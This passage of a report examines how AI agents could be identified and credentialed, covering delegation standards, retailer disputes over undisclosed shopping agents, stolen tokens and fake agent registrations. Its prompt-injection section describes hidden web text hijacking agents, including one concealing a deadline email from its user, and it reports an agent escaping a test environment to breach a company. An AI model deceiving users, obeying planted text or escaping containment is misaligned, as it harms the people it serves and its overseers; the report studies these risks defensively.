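Neither SPIFFE nor OAuth fully solves the airline's problem. With SPIFFE, the certificates come from Wayfare's internal systems, which the airline has no particular reason to trust. OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but it has no production standard for proving a chain of delegation through several agents. An individual draft called AIMS combines the two for agents and is meant to fill this gap, but its section on security considerations still read "TODO Security" when Otsuka and colleagues examined it in April 2026.

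### Verifiable credentials and outside issuers

Verifiable credentials are meant for parties with no existing relationship. Like the relationship credentials proposed for Linux developers, they are signed statements that the holder stores and presents when needed, and they often refer to the holder by a decentralized identifier (DID). Anyone can use the DID to look up a short document containing the holder's current public key. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, apply this to agents as follows:

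1. The person or company setting up an agent creates a key pair and registers a DID for the agent on a blockchain.
2. An issuer checks a claim about the agent, for example that it may book travel, and signs a credential containing the claim.
3. When the agent contacts another agent, that second agent sends it a random number.
4. The first agent signs the credential together with the number, so nobody can later reuse a recording of the answer.
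5. The second agent looks up the public keys and checks the signatures. It also asks for evidence of the first agent's current state, such as its workload.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum blockchain. They found delays in the range of seconds and estimated the blockchain fees at less than one dollar. That is acceptable for an agent that lasts for months, but even a fraction of a dollar could be too much for a subagent that exists only to compare a few fares.

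They call the system "trustless" in their paper's title, but their security analysis assumes that issuers do their job correctly. The airline would therefore still have to decide which issuers to rely on, as browser makers do with certificate authorities. Otsuka and colleagues add that somebody has to run the lists of accepted identifier types and revoked credentials. DIDs can remove the central registry of keys, but they don't make a stranger's claims more reliable.

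The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) could help establish the operator's legal identity. It oversees a worldwide system of 20-character company codes that banks already use, and a version that companies can present as a signed credential. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a GLEIF paper that recommends these credentials for payments by agents, though this use is still a proposal.

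This might work better than extended validation (EV) certificates did. The Stripe in Delaware and the Stripe in Kentucky would have different codes. The airline's software would compare the codes every time, whereas people rarely looked at the company name in their browsers. The airline would still need to find out which code belonged to the company it meant to deal with.

### China's national system

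China is building an official system for identifying agents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes seven national standards that more than 70 companies helped write. An operator registers its agent with an approved provider, which verifies the agent, gives it a unique code and issues its credentials. The provider can later suspend or revoke the credentials. Agents must check each other's credentials before working together.

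The standards are guidance, and adoption has only started. More than 2,000 agents received codes at the first issuing ceremony, according to the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经, *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, 2026). In October, a state research institute opened a trial network where operators can register their agents and look up others (Securities Times, *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*).

On 13 November 2026, eleven Chinese state and party bodies issued rules for a broader system of digital identities (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知*, 2026). Registration is voluntary. The police verify individuals, and the authorities that assign company codes verify businesses. Users can issue credentials that let someone else handle a task for them, which comes close to the delegation credential in the travel example. The rules mention agents only in Article 34, a single sentence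 that encourages people to use these identities for agents.

The rules call this system "distributed" because it uses a blockchain, but the Cyberspace Administration of China chooses who runs the blockchain, and whoever runs it publishes the list of approved credential issuers. If agents join, investigators should be able to find an agent's registered operator more easily than with Web Bot Auth, because a state body will have checked the company's identity. The government would also have considerable control over who could join.

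The main designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who vouches | What it links | How to withdraw it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The operator | A key and a web address | Remove the key and wait for stored copies to expire | Running, with a working-group draft |
| SPIFFE | The company's own identity system | A key and a running process | Let the certificate expire | Running inside companies |
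| OAuth delegation | The login service | A user, an agent and a permission | Cancel the token or let it expire | Running for one step, draft for longer chains |
| APKI | The operator's own CA | An agent, its limits and its parent agent | Let it expire after an hour, or revoke it sooner | Individual draft |
| AgentDID | The issuer of each credential | A DID, a key and claims about the agent | Change the key listed for the DID | Trial on a test network |
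| GLEIF credentials | Issuers that GLEIF oversees | A registered company and its agent | The issuer revokes the credential | Running for companies, proposed for agents |
| China's agent codes | A registration provider | An agent, its account and its code | The provider suspends or revokes the code | First codes issued, network in trial |

### What the designs still lack

Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that covers an agent from registration to retirement. They identified five gaps:

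- **Intent:** A credential can't show whether an agent is pursuing its user's goal or following instructions that an attacker has planted.
- **Delegation:** No system in use can prove which person authorised an action by an agent three or four steps down a chain.
- **Integrity:** Operators can copy an agent and its credentials, and the credentials remain valid if an attacker takes control of it.
- **Oversight:** Companies don't monitor many of their own agents, and strict rules can push staff towards unapproved ones.
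- **Cost:** Researchers still need to measure how much time, money and energy constant checking would take across very large numbers of agents.

The survey argues that engineering alone can't close these gaps. This is convincing for intent, because every signature on a $2,300 booking could be valid even though the agent had misread a price. It is less convincing for delegation, because each agent can already sign a permission for the next one. The obstacles the survey describes there are mostly practical. There is no widely used format for the chain of permissions, and no shared vocabulary for what they allow. If Wayfare's credential allows "leisure travel" and the airline's system uses "economy fares", software can't tell whether one is narrower than the other. Airlines and agent operators could agree on a short list of terms for booking flights without first agreeing on terms for everything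 an agent might do.

NIST, the US standards agency, could help bring about such agreements, but so far it has mostly published general advice. Otsuka and colleagues judged that its February 2026 concept paper took a sensible direction but did not explain how to build anything. In August, Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argued for giving agents a strong identity foundation. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting login and access tokens, which agents also use, from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agent identity, appeared in late October. NIST does not appear to have published a tested design that an airline and an outside operator could both adopt.

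## Would agents and services adopt such credentials?

Software could do nearly all the checking that PGP asked of its users, so credentials for agents ought to be far easier to use than PGP was. Getting agents to present them is harder, because a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can turn it away, as some of the largest American retailers now do. An agent working in its user's own browser can often avoid this by not identifying itself.

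### What software can take over

Debian's developers were barely glancing at passports by the end of the evening in Helsinki, but a server checks its millionth signature the same way as its first, and an ordinary one can check thousands per second. Software can also issue the credentials. Wayfare could renew its agents' certificates automatically, much as the bakery's server does with Let's Encrypt. The traveller bound for Lisbon would never see a key, and because her phone would choose it for her, she couldn't pick the wrong one, as so many of PGP's test users did.

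Automated checks don't help if they apply a bad rule. Browsers checked DigiNotar's false Google certificate correctly and accepted it, because DigiNotar was on their lists of trusted issuers. An airline's software would likewise accept any agent whose issuer was on the airline's list, so someone at the airline would have to choose those issuers well.

### What people still have to approve

A person still has to decide what the agent may do. The traveller can read "Lisbon, 3–10 May, at most $1,500" in a few seconds, but her credential also sets how far the agent may delegate to subagents, which few people would understand or want to think about.

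The agent could instead ask its user to approve each step. But if it asks 20 times a day and one request in 500 is a mistake, she will see a bad request once every 25 days on average, and by then she will probably have stopped reading the requests.

Research on phone apps suggests that people pay little attention even to occasional requests. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley studied Android's permission screens and found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. In their online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions allowed. The screens appeared when people wanted to start using the app, and an agent's requests will often arrive at a similar moment.

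Figures on agents themselves are scarcer and come mostly from the companies that sell them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is reasonable for a programmer, who can usually undo a bad edit, but riskier for someone whose agent is buying a non-refundable ticket.

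Agents differ in how often they ask users for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Four browser agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Two agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to step in once a task had started.

Asking the customer before paying seems a sensible minimum. In a November 2026 test, Visa gave shopping tasks to 22 models from 12 laboratories, according to a CNBC article excerpted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). The agents failed about 43% of the runs, and in more than half of those, or more than one run in five overall, they bought something that did not meet the customer's requirements. Visa wants to process agents' payments and benefits if shoppers look for safeguards, but the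 result is plausible. A spending cap would not catch a television of the wrong size that costs less than the limit, but a customer who looked at the order might.

### What an agent loses by identifying itself

Some operators have good reason to identify their agents. A site that recognises Wayfare's signature is less likely to mistake Wayfare's agents for an attack, and Wayfare can show which requests were not its own. But the same signature lets the site block every Wayfare agent with a single rule.

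Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, shows why an operator might prefer to stay hidden. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had "purposely configured" Comet not to identify its agent in the store, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it.

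Amazon had told Perplexity that all agents must act transparently in its store, and also that Comet was not allowed there at all. Acting transparently would only have made Comet easier to block. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts Perplexity's reply that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling. It may be true both that Comet hid from Amazon and that Amazon wanted it gone for commercial reasons.

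The courts have so far decided a narrower question, which is whether Perplexity broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking:

- On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that it had, and barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order during the appeal.
- On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. It held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person" under the law.
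- On 10 September, it left that decision in place after Amazon challenged it (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

The September decision is the latest ruling, but the case continues in the lower court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. The August opinion leaves room for this. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in this case and said Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether this leaves users exposed to claims.

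The ruling doesn't require agents to identify themselves or Amazon to admit those that do. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, an agent that Meta had launched 12 days earlier. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse could not see people's passwords. Amazon had also asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, so better identification alone would probably not have satisfied it.

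OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index that signed its web requests. Yet TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported in September that Amazon planned to block OpenAI's agents too.

A shop could also charge agents for access or show them higher prices. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to work with outside agents eventually, given the right "value exchange", which suggests that somebody will have to pay. The disputes so far have been about access, though higher prices are a plausible worry.

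Walmart gives operators a reason to identify their agents. In October 2026 it announced that it would admit outside agents, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). Each agent gets its own profile within the customer's account, and the customer sets its spending limit. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, welcomed Muse in the same week that Amazon blocked it (Goswami, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, 2026).

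Elsewhere the rules vary from site to site. According to Slashdot's excerpt, Coach and Gap let agents browse but not check out, while eBay, Kohl's and United Airlines block or limit them. Shops with their own agents have a reason to refuse others. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) reports that Williams Sonoma banned outside agents and kept Olive, its own "AI Sous Chef".

### How many agents identify themselves?

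Staufer and colleagues found that most agents gave websites little help in recognising them:

| What the developer documented | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| A stable software name and internet addresses that sites can check | 7 |
| A software name that looks like ordinary Chrome, used from home or local addresses | 6 |
| A cryptographic signature on each request | 1 |

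The 21 include business tools whose makers leave it to their customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI, so this figure is weak evidence of how agents behave on other companies' websites. The six that resembled Chrome are more worrying, and so is Browser Use, whose maker advertised browsing "like a human" and getting past systems that block bots.

The researchers relied on public documents and letters to developers, and did not test the agents themselves. Only 23% of the companies had responded in any form by publication. Some agents may therefore identify themselves without their makers documenting it, and others may not do what their makers promise. The figures are also a year old, from before Muse existed or Walmart offered agents anything in return.

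### Agents that look like the customer

When someone logs in to an airline's website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a random code that the browser sends back with every later request. The airline uses the cookie to recognize the logged-in customer. If an agent takes over that browser, its requests carry the same cookie and come from the same device and internet address. The airline may notice unusually fast clicking, but an agent can avoid this by slowing down.

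An agent running on its operator's servers is easier to spot, because its requests come from a data centre and it usually uses a different browser. It can also sign its requests without involving the user's device. Strict rules for recognisable agents may therefore push operators to run agents in the user's own browser, where services can see less.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends preparing for agents both with and without credentials. When an agent presents credentials, the service should check who runs it and what the person it acts for has allowed, and keep a record. When it presents none, the service should limit the action itself. Loosemore suggests spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person before anything serious, a receipt, and a way to undo the result. A valid login should count as evidence that someone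 controls the account, not that a human took the action.

The airline could message the traveller's phone before charging her $2,300, whether she or an agent had made the booking. It could also let her cancel. American rules already require airlines to let customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, or to hold the fare for that long, on most tickets booked at least a week before departure.

This is good advice because it doesn't depend on detecting the agent, and it also protects people from thieves and their own typing errors. But every extra confirmation annoys customers who never use agents, and they will get used to pressing "yes". An agent that can read the traveller's messages might answer for her. The airline still wouldn't know which company ran the agent. Loosemore's firm, Public Digital, advises organisations on such changes and so has an interest in persuading them to prepare,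 but he admits that nobody knows how quickly agents will arrive or whether methods used for payments will work for health or housing.

American Express took a blunter approach in November 2026, when it warned customers that agents signing in with their login details might no longer be able to connect. This could move agents to a channel where they identify themselves, if the company offers one and can detect agents that use customers' logins.

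### Keybase, Sovrin and government wallets

Better software was not enough to get earlier decentralized identity systems widely adopted. Keybase, launched in 2014, made PGP keys much easier to check. A user posted a signed statement on her Twitter or GitHub account, and Keybase's software confirmed that her key had signed it. People who knew her work on GitHub could then find her key without a passport or an introducer, which is close to what Laurie and Krafft had wanted. But most people had no use for a verified key, because no bank or employer asked for one. In 2019 Keybase helped give away a cryptocurrency to its users, but the giveaway ended early after many fake accounts signed up. Zoom bought the company in 2020 and assigned its team to Zoom's own security.

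The Sovrin network, which opened in 2017, offered a shared blockchain where credential issuers could publish DIDs and keys. Outside organisations volunteered to run its servers. The foundation behind it set a deadline of the end of March 2025 to shut down the main network. Sovrin had a problem much like Garfinkel's "Public Key Deadlock". People had little reason to collect credentials because few services accepted them, and services had little reason to start accepting them while so few people held any.

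The European Union is trying to break this deadlock by law. The regulation that obliges browsers to display website owners' names also requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Public services have to accept the wallets, and banks and some other private companies must do so about a year later. This guarantees that wallets exist and that important services accept them, which Sovrin never managed, but residents can still decline to use the wallets and may not find them useful.

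In the travel example, such a wallet could replace the bank and certify the key the traveller uses to sign her instructions. It would not identify Wayfare, and the airline would still need a reason to ask for either credential.

### Who could make credentials necessary?

Browser makers could enforce certificates because a browser can always detect when a website has none. A shop can't enforce agent credentials the same way, because a request without one may come from a dishonest agent or from a human customer, and no shop will turn away all its human customers. An enforcer must therefore control something else that agents need.

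| Possible enforcer | What it could offer or withhold | Main weakness | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment networks | Approval of a payment, or protection from fraud losses | They see only purchases | Fees on agents' payments |
| Content-delivery companies | Easy passage through checks for bots | Agents in a customer's browser look human | Sales of bot protection |
| Large shops | Access to accounts and checkout | Each sets its own rules | Promotion of their own agents |
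| Browser and phone makers | Permission for an agent to control other apps | Operators can use their own browsers | Promotion of their own agents |
| Governments | Legal permission to operate | Foreign operators may ignore them | None directly, but more control |

Payment networks look best placed to get credentials adopted for shopping, because they can reward identification without having to detect every unidentified agent. Since October 2015, American card networks have generally made whichever of the shop or the bank had not adopted chip cards pay for losses from counterfeit cards. Shops could keep using old terminals, but doing so became expensive. A network could cover a shop's losses when an agent had a valid credential and leave the shop to pay otherwise. Shops would then have a reason to ask for credentials and to favor agents that had them.

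Content-delivery companies stand between visitors and many websites, so they can check signatures for sites that would never install the software themselves. Cloudflare alone serves about a fifth of all websites. Thibault Meunier, one of the two engineers who designed Web Bot Auth's signatures, works there, and Visa worked with Cloudflare to develop its Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses the same kind of signature. Having these companies check signatures could spread credentials quickly, just as IdenTrust's one signature led most browsers to trust Let's Encrypt's certificates. Cloudflare also sells protection from bots, and it has helped write the rules for recognising them.

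Outside shopping, no company has as much leverage. An agent that files a complaint or applies for benefits doesn't pay anyone, so a government would probably have to set the rules for its own services.

None of these enforcers handles much agent traffic yet. The consultancy Bain estimated that agents made 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide, accounting for 0.2% of total value, CNBC reported in November 2026. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that about a quarter of Muse's 10 million users were shopping with an agent, which would be about 2.5 million people. These figures don't show how many agents could prove who ran them.

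Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, says it recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic (Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*). A figure this large calls for more caution, because the traffic could still be small if it started from a tiny base, and Cheq's business depends on retailers believing that agent traffic is large.

### The danger of gatekeepers

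If a few companies decide which agents count as trustworthy, they can keep out competitors. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed by the digital-rights group EFF, supported Perplexity in the appeal. Mozilla joined the brief, although it is itself a gatekeeper for certificates. After the ruling, EFF complained that "big players use the CFAA [the hacking law] to bully upstarts and innovators". If Amazon required a credential, it could use that requirement to block rivals without a lawsuit.

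The best reply is that websites already have gatekeepers, which often have to guess which agents to block. According to the CNBC article, an August 2026 audit found that Target sometimes blocked shopping agents by accident. The auditor, Billions Network, sells security for agents and so has an interest in finding such mistakes, but they are plausible. A signature would at least let a small operator show that its agent was not the bot that attacked the site last week. Web Bot Auth also lets any operator publish a key on its own domain without permission from Cloudflare or anyone else.

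This is a good argument for signatures, but a weaker one for lists of approved agents. A new operator with a valid signature is still unknown to the shop, which can ignore it as easily as PGP ignored signatures from people its user did not know. The conflict of interest is also worse than it was with certificates. Chrome gained little by removing Symantec, whereas Amazon sells through its own agent and gains directly when a rival agent can't shop there. Retailers and payment networks could reduce the danger by publishing their conditions and applying them to every operator, including themselves. Amazon's current rule would not meet that standard, because an outside agent can't satisfy it by identifying itself.

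## Would agent credentials withstand theft, hijacking and false registration?

Once shops accept agent credentials, criminals have a reason to target them. They can steal a credential, hijack the agent that holds it by misleading it, or register their own agents under false names. Short lifetimes and spending limits can keep the damage from theft fairly small. Hijacking is harder to stop because the credential is still valid and its rightful holder still has it. The risk of false registration depends mostly on how much a new identity costs.

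### The Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to potential customers. It held OAuth tokens for those companies' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records. Anyone with a copy of a token could read the same records Drift could.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that an intruder had access to the GitHub account of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts from Salesforce accounts ran from 8 to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use. The intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email feature on 9 August, but investigators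 confirmed this only on 28 August. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Revoking the tokens didn't end the problem, because the intruder had searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems. Customers had to find and replace those too.

The response was faster at OpenCode, which makes a programming agent. On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder reached one of its older systems and may have seen keys that customers use to pay for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OpenCode emailed the affected customers, 1.4% of its hosted service's users, the next morning. But customers had to revoke each key themselves with the company that issued it, because deleting the key from OpenCode left it working.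 One user reported losing $1,700, though OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied a key.

Many owners never revoke their keys. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026. A thief can try them all, though some may protect nothing valuable.

### What a short lifetime changes

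Agent certificates last an hour under Sharif's draft, so a thief could use a stolen certificate and its key for about 30 minutes on average, even if nobody noticed the theft or revoked the certificate. This would be a large improvement for the owners in GitGuardian's data.

An app that uses short-lived credentials still needs a way to get new ones. With OAuth, it often holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires. A thief who copies the refresh token can do the same until somebody revokes it, and Salesloft had to revoke both access and refresh tokens. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used an AI hacking tool called ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that apps use to identify themselves, which would let an attacker act as the app.

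A thief can also use one credential to get another that lasts longer. In April 2026 an attacker broke into Context.ai, an AI tool used by an employee of the web-hosting company Vercel. Vercel (2026) says the attacker used that breach to take over the employee's Google account, and from there got into Vercel's systems and read customers' stored settings. Once the attacker had taken over the account, expiry of the first credential would have made no difference.

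Thirty minutes is also a long time for software. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a criminal used a team of AI agents to compromise that many credentials in that time. A program that has stolen the traveller's credential and its key could buy a ticket within seconds, so her $1,500 limit would protect her more than the expiry time.

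A stolen credential is less useful if it is tied to a key that the thief can't copy. The traveller's credential already works only with the booking agent's key. If Wayfare keeps that private key in a hardware device that makes signatures but never reveals the key, an intruder can use the key only while controlling Wayfare's server. The hardware limits how long misuse can last but doesn't rule it out, as DigiNotar's intruder misused keys held in such a device.

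Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key, revoking it stops all ten, and investigators can't tell from the logs which agent a thief was imitating.

### A valid signature on the wrong order

An attacker can hijack an agent without stealing its key. Agents read web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote, and some of that text may mislead an agent into doing what the writer wants. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

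Suppose the traveller's agent is comparing hotels in Lisbon, and text on one page misleads it into paying $600 for a room that doesn't exist. The order matches her city and dates, and the price is within her limit. The agent signs it, Wayfare adds its signature, and every check passes.

The signatures prove that Wayfare's agent placed the order. The bank wants to know whether the traveller wanted the room, and it assumes she did because the agent works for her. The hijacker has made that assumption false without altering the signatures. Revoking the agent's key wouldn't help much, since the agent would be just as easy to mislead with a new one.

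PGP and web certificates partly shared this problem. A hacked website keeps its valid certificate and delivers the attacker's pages under it, and Jia Tan's signatures on xz were valid too. But the attacker of a website has to break in, and Jia Tan spent two years earning the right to sign. Someone who wants to hijack an agent only has to write something it will read, and reading strangers' text is part of its job. A web server can't be persuaded by text. People can be talked into signing things, as Debian's keysigning parties showed, but a PGP user usually decides about each signature.

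Agents can also mislead one another without faking their identities. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave in which an agent could attract most of the available tasks by exaggerating its abilities in its public description.

### How often does manipulation work?

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public competition to test how easily AI agents can be hijacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

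In most scenarios the agent's final message also had to hide what had happened. In one, an agent sorting emails marked one about an important contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary, so the user would have had no reason to look further.

Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. That is reasonable for a single attempt, but real attackers can try again. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When the model operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, an attacker's first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With safeguards, attackers had succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt. In a restricted programming environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

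Newer models do much better. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. They failed in all 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 used a web browser. Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on the external test. These results come from the company that sells the models, and a fixed set of scenarios may miss new attacks. Gray Swan has therefore kept repeating its competition with outside participants, as recently as August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

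A low success rate can still pay if the attacker reaches enough agents. If a million agents read the page about the hotel and one in 10,000 is misled, the attacker gets 100 bookings, or $60,000. The agents' mistakes probably won't be independent, because many agents run on the same few models. Dziemian and colleagues found some attacks that worked on several families of models.

A delegation credential can limit the damage, since an agent that may only book travel can't empty a bank account. But such limits help least when the harmful action is close to the agent's real task, as the actions in the competition deliberately were. Booking the false hotel, for example, is within the permissions the traveller signed.

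### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Someone can also make new agents instead of stealing or hijacking existing ones. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted a lot of attention in early 2026, partly because it seemed to have so many members. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read Moltbook's database, which listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner (*Hacking Moltbook*). Fortune (2026) reported 1.6 million agents a few days later. Moltbook didn't limit how fast agents could sign up, so one person could register millions of them with a short program.

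Moltbook could not verify that its members were agents, since people could post directly and pass as one. Its database also exposed the tokens for all the agents, so a stranger could have taken over any account. Moltbook fixed the last of these flaws a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

The 88 is an average, and a few owners may have had most of the agents. An owner can have a legitimate reason to run many agents, as Wayfare may run thousands of copies for its customers. But if a service treats each agent as a separate party, one person can cast thousands of votes, collect thousands of new-customer discounts, or return under a new name after every ban. Trust scores like those in Sharif's draft have the same weakness unless new agents start with a poor score, because an operator can abandon an agent with a bad score and register another.

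PGP resisted large numbers of false identities by ignoring signatures from people the user didn't know, but a shop that wants new customers can't do this.

### What would a deposit deter?

A false registration stops being worthwhile, on average, when

*c* + *p* × *F* > *g*

Here *c* is the cost of registering, *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty after detection, and *g* is what the attacker gains from one false identity. A bond is a deposit that the operator loses if the service catches it cheating, so the bond is part of *F*.

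Suppose registration costs $1, each false identity earns its owner $50, and the service catches 20% of them. The only penalty for being caught is losing the bond.

| Bond | Expected cost of one false identity | Expected profit | Detection rate at which profit reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 + 0.2 × $10 = $3 | $47 | None: certain detection costs only $11 |
| $1,000 | $1 + 0.2 × $1,000 = $201 | −$151 | 4.9% |

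An attacker with a thousand false identities earns about $47,000 if the bond is $10, but loses about $151,000 if it is $1,000. The larger bond also requires the attacker to deposit a million dollars up front.

The larger bond would also be expensive for honest operators. If Wayfare had to deposit $1,000 for each of 10,000 agents, it would tie up $10 million, which at 5% interest costs $500,000 a year. A single $1,000 bond for the whole company would cost only $50 a year, but then a criminal could put a thousand agents behind one bond and gain $50,000 at an expected cost of $201. The bond therefore has to grow with the amount of business an operator's agents do, not just with the number of operators or agents.

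Somebody also has to decide who loses a bond. If the service wrongly takes the $1,000 bond from 1% of honest operators, the average cost per honest operator is $10, but a new company may not be able to afford losing the full $1,000 while it appeals.

Even a $1,000 bond is too small when a false identity is very valuable. Fox Tempest's customers paid at least $5,000 to have malware signed, so they would have treated losing the bond as a business expense. A bond doesn't deter thieves and hijackers, because they risk the victim's deposit, not their own.

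### Companies and persons

An issuer could instead accept only registered companies and check that they exist. Groups working on such checks for agents include GLEIF, which oversees the company codes described earlier, and the FIDO Alliance (McConvey, 2026, *Agents are going rogue*). This raises the cost of a false identity, but perhaps not by much. Carroll spent $177 and less than an hour on the second Stripe and its certificate. That expense would stop someone who gains $50 per identity, unless one company can register any number of agents.

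Criminals who expect to gain more can form a real company or steal the identity of one. If they steal an identity, the penalty falls on the company it belongs to, so *F* is close to zero for the criminals. Vetting still helps against mass registration, and an airline could set a low limit for new companies until they have a record.

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes credentials that limit how many identities each person can have. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them only one credential. The person can then prove to a website that they hold one without revealing their name. They appear under a different pseudonym on each site, so sites can't combine their data about them. A person could also attach such a proof to an agent.

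If Moltbook had allowed ten agents per person, 1.5 million agents would have needed at least 150,000 people. A site could also keep a banned person from returning, since the same credential would always produce the same pseudonym there. But if a site accepts credentials from five issuers, one person may be able to get one from each. A personhood credential also suits a voter or a shopper better than a company like Wayfare, which legitimately needs thousands of agents.

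People can also rent out their credentials. In May 2023 CoinDesk reported that a black market in China offered World ID, a credential based on an iris scan, for $30 or less. Someone who gains $50 from each false identity could still profit at that price. Issuers can ask holders to prove again that they are present, for example with a face scan, but someone renting out a credential will cooperate. The one-per-person limit still makes large attacks harder, because the attacker has to find and pay a new person every time. But the ban falls on the person who lent the credential, who may not mind if they never used the site.

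### Careless issuers and public logs

An airline that accepts agents from 50 issuers depends on the most careless of them, as browsers do with CAs. False credentials in the name of an existing operator have a fairly simple remedy. Wayfare could publish on its domain which issuer it uses, and the airline's software could reject credentials from any other. Websites can publish a similar record, but they rely on the CAs to check it, whereas the airline would check Wayfare's record itself.

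Having companies name their issuer on their own domain doesn't stop a false company, which can choose the laxest issuer and name it truthfully. The airline could respond by asking for a larger bond or allowing only small purchases when it has little confidence in an issuer. Browsers have fewer options, since they mostly either accept a certificate or warn people away from the site.

Issuers also have to protect their own systems. WorkOS sells login and identity services to other companies, including services for agents. On 25 October 2026, an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment got into an internal WorkOS tool that accepted an easily guessed credential. *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) says the company noticed only five days later, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. The breach was much less serious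 than DigiNotar's because the agent reached sales and customer-support records, not the systems that handle logins, but both breaches involved a weak password and slow detection.

A public log of credentials, which Sharif's draft includes, would let Wayfare notice a credential it had not requested. It would not reveal a theft or a hijacking, because neither requires a new credential. Nobody would complain about a false company's entry either, because the name belongs to nobody else. Outsiders could still look for patterns, such as a month-old company registering 50,000 agents in one night. At Moltbook, outsiders learned how few owners there were only because the site had left its database open.

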